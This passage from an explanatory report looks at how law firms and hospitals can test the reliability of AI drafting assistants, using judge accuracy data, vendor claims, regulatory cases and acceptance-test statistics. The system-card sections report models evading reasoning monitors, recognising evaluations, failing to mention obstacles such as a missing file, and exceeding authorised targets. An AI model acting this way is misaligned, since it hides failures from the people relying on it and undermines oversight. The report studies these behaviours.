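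The results also depend on how the separate answers are combined into a verdict. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing allergy hardly changes the average. With the same answers and the same rate of false alarms, averaging caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that missed a critical fact caught 20.6%. Grading contract clauses by their worst defect has the same advantage.

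The table shows how the methods did on the main test. The last column applies those rates to a hospital where 15% of notes have an important omission, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in the commercial scribes' notes.

| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged | Share of passed notes that still have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight, by score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
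| Yes or no, eight votes, asked about completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | 13.0% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |

Of the notes passed by the best of the eight, 14.8% have an omission, compared with 15% before any check, so a pass gives the hospital almost no information. The single prompt is a clear improvement, but it still misses almost two-thirds of the omissions. Both of the newer methods did better on critical facts. Separate checks caught 39.7% of those omissions, and the single prompt caught 58.9%. Neither method works well when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 7% of these omissions, and the rule based on separate checks caught none.

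These rates may not hold in a real hospital. When the researchers tried the single prompt on notes from the commercial scribes, it gave full marks to only 55.8% of the notes in which their earlier audit had found no errors, so the original threshold no longer worked. A hospital would have to set a new threshold using its own notes. A judge from another model family was somewhat better at finding omissions, but it was still far better at finding added or altered text.

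This weakness may also have affected the researchers' count of scribe errors. Their panel of models confirmed 32.2% of the candidate wrong doses but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors the panel confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in four earlier audits by people. The studies looked at different scribes and used different standards, so the gap doesn't directly measure what the panel missed, but such a gap would be expected if the panel were poor at noticing omissions.

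### Who else might catch it

The clinician who signs the note is the last check. Fox and colleagues report an experiment with planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and only a quarter to a third of either. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete. The experiment gives little support to the plausible argument in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) that omissions are harder for clinicians to correct than invented statements, because clinicians have to recall the visit to notice that something is missing.

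A law firm can make its reviewers' task easier. When an assistant edits a contract, ordinary comparison software can mark every word that changed from the old version. For a new draft, a lawyer can list the agreed terms before reading it and then look for each one. Harvey's legal benchmark uses rubrics in much the same way, so it is better at catching a missing risk than a judge that gives one overall mark.

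Rigid checks can also reject correct work. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of editing office files, describes a checker that rejected the exact approved figure because its reference value had been rounded. The checker also rejected a correctly stated exclusion that didn't use the expected phrase. A firm can find such false alarms by reading the rejected drafts. To find omissions that its checker missed, it also has to compare some of the drafts that passed with the client's instructions.

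## What developers claim and what would support it

Lawyers spend time comparing drafts with a client's instructions. How much of that work a vendor's own testing could replace depends on what the vendor claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The new version drafts better contracts than the old one | Both versions attempt the same tasks under the same grading, and the gap is too large to be luck |
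| Fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error | A written definition of a serious error, and a large enough random sample of real work |
| The product drafts to the standard of a commercial lawyer | A limit for each serious kind of failure, and results from lawyers' ordinary work that stay within those limits |

OpenAI's claims for GPT-6.2 Astra are mostly comparisons with other models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, but noted that Fable's score excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two scores therefore don't cover the same set of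 tasks, and the exclusion could have favored either model.

The choice of test cases can also favour the newer model. GPT-6 Astra refused far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of attacks, but OpenAI says it told its attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. Some of the gain may therefore come from how OpenAI chose the attacks, as may also be true of its test on user-reported errors. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores from different system cards, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and data.

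Developers also claim that their models are fit for professional work. OpenAI promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" on the launch page for GPT-6.2. Newsroom America reports that the company also believes GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists, citing a lead of 9 points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. A lead like that shows only how the models rank against each other. To show that the contracts GPT-6.2 drafts match industry standards, OpenAI would have to name the standards and have practising lawyers grade a representative sample against them. The closest public test is Harvey's set of long legal assignments, where GPT-6.2 Astra met every criterion on only about one task in six.

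### What a system card covers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, mostly covers dangerous abilities and misconduct. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its risk framework for cybersecurity, and the lower "High" level for biological and chemical threats and for AI self-improvement. These findings matter a great deal for public safety, but they are almost no help in judging whether an assistant gets notice periods right.

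The card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar emphasis. Its section on hallucinations is about one page long, while the one on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is about 28. Health is the only profession-related subject with its own section in the main body. The card also explains where OpenAI got many of its prompts.

| What OpenAI tested | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | Difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models handled poorly |
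| Resistance to known jailbreaks | Attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models |
| Factual errors | Conversations that users had flagged |
| Misaligned behaviour at work | More than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |

OpenAI began testing models on difficult conversations from real use because recent models were scoring near the maximum on its older safety tests. It warns, as it does in its card for GPT-5.6, that error rates on these tests don't represent error rates in average traffic. It repeats the warning for its tests of how the model treats teenagers.

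*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the newer card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but were easier to jailbreak in some respects, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

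Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores are a sign that alignment is falling behind, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and alignment to get harder as models become more capable. He doesn't measure either trend.

The finding most relevant to a law firm is that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a lawyer tells the assistant to follow last year's supply contract, but the attachment doesn't open. If the assistant drafts from general knowledge without reporting the problem, the contract will look complete, and the lawyer will have no reason to suspect that it isn't based on last year's. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A firm that uses a different product would have to check whether that product includes similar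 instructions and whether they work on contracts.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro is much shorter. It lists uses that Google considered well suited to the model, such as advanced coding and work with long inputs, and warns that the model, like other language models, may hallucinate. OpenAI's warnings are more useful because they concern particular tests and explain how a reader might misinterpret the scores. A lawyer still couldn't use either company's card to estimate how many contracts would contain a serious error.

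### Claims that outsiders checked

Some vendors have made much stronger claims than these, and researchers and regulators have examined a few of them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

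The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before running the test, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, so the vendors' search tools probably helped.

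LexisNexis's claim was narrower than it sounded. A lawyer who saw "hallucination-free" could easily have expected more than working links, but a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Some of the test questions were deliberately awkward, such as those with a false premise, so the percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary research. Still, one confirmed counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a tool never hallucinates. The products date from 2024, and later versions may do much better.

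In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. The settlement imposed no fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing, so the case didn't establish the product's true error rate. Pieces agreed to explain what any accuracy figures in its advertising mean and how it calculates them. Hospitals would need this to interpret the claim, because the rate could be per summary, per sentence or per fact, and could count errors before or after a person had corrected them.

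The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against two other companies in 2025. One of them, DoNotPay, had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and prohibited it from claiming, without adequate evidence, that its product performs like a real lawyer.

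Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and that the model behind it had been trained only to classify academic writing. The FTC's order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims. The tool isn't an assistant, but the vendor of an AI contract drafter could also advertise good results on one kind of text to people who work with another.

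### What the EU AI Act requires

American regulators in these cases objected to misleading statements. The European Union's AI Act also regulates accuracy itself, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. They must also state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general minimum percentage, since an acceptable rate for one purpose could be dangerous for another. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

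Under the Act, a law firm's drafting assistant would not normally be high-risk, but the high-risk list includes systems that help courts research and interpret the law, and some medical AI is covered through medical device rules. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as telling companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. They don't have to show that the model is accurate at each task a customer might give it, so a firm that buys a general assistant for contracts will usually have to obtain its own evidence of accuracy.

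### Designing a test for the contract assistant

The firm can get this evidence from an acceptance test, which uses representative work rather than cases chosen to make the assistant fail. Suppose the partner wants to show that fewer than 2.5% of drafts contain a severe failure, the same limit as in Zhao's billing example.

The firm should draw its test cases at random from all the contract requests it received over, say, the past year. If a partner chooses them, they may be more interesting or better documented than usual. The firm should leave each request and its attachments unchanged. Past requests aren't a perfect guide to future ones, because lawyers wrote them for colleagues and may write differently to an AI assistant. The firm can reduce this problem by running the assistant alongside its normal work for a month, without sending the assistant's drafts to clients.

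Before anyone sees a draft, the lawyers should write down what counts as a severe failure. Their list might include a missing or altered liability cap, a wrong party or price, a term that contradicts the client's instructions, an invented legal authority, and failure to mention that a necessary document was missing. An awkward recital would be counted separately. If the lawyers decide whether an omission was serious after they know how it affects the result, they will be tempted to excuse it.

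The firm also needs to test the graders. It can plant known failures in some drafts and record how many the graders catch, and it can have two lawyers grade some drafts separately. If the lawyers know which drafts contain planted failures, or that a batch is a test, they will probably read more closely than usual.

The firm also has to keep the whole system at one version, including its instructions and reasoning setting. If the vendor lets customers keep a dated version of the model, the firm should use one. It should also record the date of the search index, since an index update can change a draft even when the model stays the same.

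### How many clean drafts are enough

Suppose the assistant produces a severe failure with probability p on each draft, and the drafts are independent. The probability of n drafts in a row without a severe failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2.5%, the probability of 119 clean drafts would be 0.975¹¹⁹, or just under 5%. With a higher failure rate, it would be even lower. So if all 119 drafts are clean, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5%. The 95% describes the procedure, which would wrongly pass an assistant at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular assistant is below the limit.

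To find the number of clean drafts needed for any limit p, the firm can solve (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean independent drafts needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 2.5% | 119 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The last row shows how many clean trials a claim like Pieces' would need if it had no other support. If a clinician took five minutes to check each summary, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours. A model judge would take much less time, but in the tests on clinical notes such judges missed many omissions, so a clean result from one would be much weaker evidence.

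On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Twenty independent runs without a failure would be enough to establish an improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would have only about two chances in a million of producing that result. But twenty runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and a hundred with a rate of up to 3%.

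A zero-failure test will also often reject a good assistant. An assistant with a true severe failure rate of 1%, well within the firm's limit, has only about a 30% chance of producing 119 drafts without a severe failure. The firm could instead plan a longer test that allows one severe failure in 188 drafts or two in 250. Passing either test would support the same claim that the severe failure rate is below 2.5%. The assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass the 250-draft test about 54% of the time.

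The firm must choose the plan in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure until it gets 119 clean drafts, even a bad assistant may eventually pass. An assistant at the 2.5% limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Changing the instructions between tests is reasonable and may well improve the assistant. The firm should still finish with a test on fresh cases, and be less confident in the result if it made earlier attempts.

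### When graders miss failures

The calculation so far assumes that the graders catch every severe failure. If they catch only 70%, a true failure rate of 2.5% shows up as 1.75%, and the firm needs 170 drafts with no recorded failure, rather than 119, to support the same claim. With 119 drafts, it could claim only that the rate is below about 3.6%.

The 70% is an estimate. If the graders catch 28 of 40 planted failures, their true detection rate could plausibly be nearer 55% or 80%. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own failures. The firm should treat the correction as a reason for a longer test or better grading, not as a precise adjustment.

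### When drafts fail together

Independence is often the least realistic assumption. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. For example, a firm might collect seven drafts from each of 17 client matters, for a total of 119. The seven drafts for a matter could all use the same precedent and contain the same unusual definition, so an assistant that misreads the definition in one draft may misread it in the others.

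Statisticians often make a rough correction with

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of drafts per matter and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a matter, which ranges from 0 if the outcomes are unrelated to 1 if all the drafts for a matter succeed or fail together. The table gives the approximate claim that 119 clean drafts would support in each case.

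| Correlation within a matter | Effective trials | Severe failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 17 | 16% |

The firm can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because there are no failures to compare. The safest solution is to take one draft from each of 119 matters. If the firm instead ran one request 119 times, it would learn how consistently the assistant handles that request but almost nothing about the other contracts.

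A single fault can affect drafts for more than one client. If the search index goes down for an afternoon, every draft from that afternoon might lack the firm's standard clauses. Testing over several weeks makes one unusually good or bad day less likely to determine the result.

### When the model changes

The bound applies only to the version that produced the drafts. Suppose the vendor updates the model halfway through the trial, after 60 clean drafts, and the new version produces another 59. The firm has 119 clean drafts, but only 59 come from the version it will use. Those 59 support a bound of 5%, not the 2.5% that 119 drafts from one version would support. To combine the two sets, the firm would need some reason to believe that the new version is at least as reliable on contracts as the old one.

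OpenAI's smaller models show how quickly this can happen. The company added GPT-6 Sol to its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 22, 2026. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update, on October 7, and launched GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. A firm that needed six weeks to collect and grade its drafts could have finished just as the model's replacement launched.

Evidence about an old version keeps some value after an update. Zhao notes that software engineers have methods for applying evidence from one version to the next, though the assumptions need justifying. A simpler first step is to run the earlier requests through the new version and look for failures that the old version avoided, which can quickly expose a serious decline. But if the firm has already adjusted its instructions to suit those requests, good results on them may be misleading. It will need to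 test the new version on new requests before it can make the original claim again.

### What developers can reasonably test

Developers have a good reason not to run such tests for every customer. To support a claim of "below 1%" for a thousand different jobs, OpenAI would need at least 299,000 clean drafts, reports and notes, each graded by someone who knew the job. It would have to start again with the next version, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also doesn't have each customer's templates or know which mistakes that customer considers severe.

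Samples of real traffic partly make up for the limits of invented tests, which often lack the messy instructions and unfinished files of real tasks. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also continues to monitor the categories in its safety tests after a launch, which can reveal problems that no one thought to simulate.

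The simulation was large for an AI test, but even if all 54,000 tasks had been independent and free of severe failures, it would have supported only a claim that the severe failure rate was below about 1 in 18,000, not 1 in 100,000. It also used OpenAI's own coding work and counted flags for misconduct, which don't include ordinary mistakes. The result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that setting, but a law firm would need to replay its own requests to learn how Astra handles contracts.

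Some limitations also get lost when a developer shortens its account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the system card's finding about flags but omits the caveat that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests can show about behaviour elsewhere. A buyer who relies on the overview sees the same number without that reason for caution.

Customers' tests can also supply some of the missing evidence. Harvey's staff know far more about legal drafting than OpenAI's, and their early trials can uncover problems that a general test would miss. But a favourable quotation on a launch page doesn't replace the results. Other firms need to know how many documents Harvey tested, how it chose them, and how many contained a severe failure.

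Vendors could also pool customers' results, with the clients' permission. If 50 law firms each supplied six randomly chosen requests from different matters, and careful graders found no severe failures in the 300 drafts, the vendor could claim an average failure rate below 1% across those firms. Each firm would know much less about its own work, because six drafts without a severe failure are compatible with a severe failure rate of up to 39%. A firm with unusual contracts would still need to test more drafts itself.
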